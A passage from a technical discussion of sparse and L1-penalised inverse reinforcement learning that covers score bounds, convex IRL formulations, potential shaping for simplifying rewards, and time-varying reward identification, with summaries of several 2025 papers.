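At λ = 0.1, the larger reward is the penalty at 0, which is the best single reward. The switch happens at λ = 0.2, so at λ = 0.3 the larger reward is the one at +2 instead. Finding the global maximum of a concave penalised problem can therefore still lead to the wrong state.

The scores in the table leave out the penalty term. A penalised fit with at most k non-zero rewards belongs to the sparse family, so its score is a lower bound on the best score with k rewards. But the penalty shrinks the rewards it keeps, so the bound can be very loose. Refitting the chosen states without the penalty can only tighten it. If the penalised fit has more than k non-zero rewards, its score is not a lower bound on the sparse score until the extra states are dropped and the remaining rewards are scored again.

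The L1 norm can also give an upper bound if the rewards have a maximum size. A table with a single nonzero reward of size at most 3 belongs to the convex set of tables whose absolute values sum to at most 3. The best score in that set is 0.603, so the best single reward scores between 0.495 and 0.603.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) applies an L1 penalty to a different objective, which Ng and Russell proposed in 2000. The method requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state and maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states. On a 16 by 16 grid, a standard solver took 1.65 seconds. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states, and the cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85. The other 6% of states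 probably have several tied actions, because the constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere.

This objective is not a likelihood, and it gives states the agent never visits the same weight as those it does. The margin grows with the size of the reward, so the rewards need a cap. The objective also can't represent mistakes. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has no single action to enter as the expert's choice, and using its most common move would make it indistinguishable from a mouse that never fails. When the recorded behaviour is inconsistent, the method may return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues relax the constraints so that they apply only within segments of a trajectory where the agent pursues one subgoal.

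They describe most other IRL formulations as non-convex and include maximum entropy among their examples, but maximum-entropy IRL is convex when the reward is tabular and the transitions are known. Their method can still suggest candidate rewards for a score. With such a reward held fixed, a concave search over β gives a valid lower bound.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) applies L1 and quadratic penalties to the change in the weights at each iteration. This makes each update sparse, but all the weights can still be non-zero after many updates.

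A fitted reward can also be made easier to read without changing the score, because potential shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Jenner and Gleave search over shaped versions of a given reward for the one that minimizes the L1 norm or a similar objective. On a 10 by 10 grid, they applied several kinds of shaping to a reward for a single goal square, and their method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy, because shaping could not remove the errors in them. The number of non-zero rewards is therefore a poor measure of complexity unless the reward is first simplified in this way.

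Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also choose among rewards that fit equally well. They let the reward change over time and look for the one that reproduces a given policy exactly with the fewest changes. This problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, even though the number of changes is not convex in the reward and sparsity problems of this kind are hard in general. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends an interval backwards for as long as one reward can explain the policy throughout it, which it checks by solving linear equations. It then starts a new interval.

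The method relies on a lemma that the soft values at the end of an interval do not affect whether a fixed reward exists for that interval. The printed proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, so the reward is no longer fixed. The lemma is still true, because adding the same function of the state to the soft values at every step changes the reward by the same potential-shaping term at every step, so the reward stays fixed.
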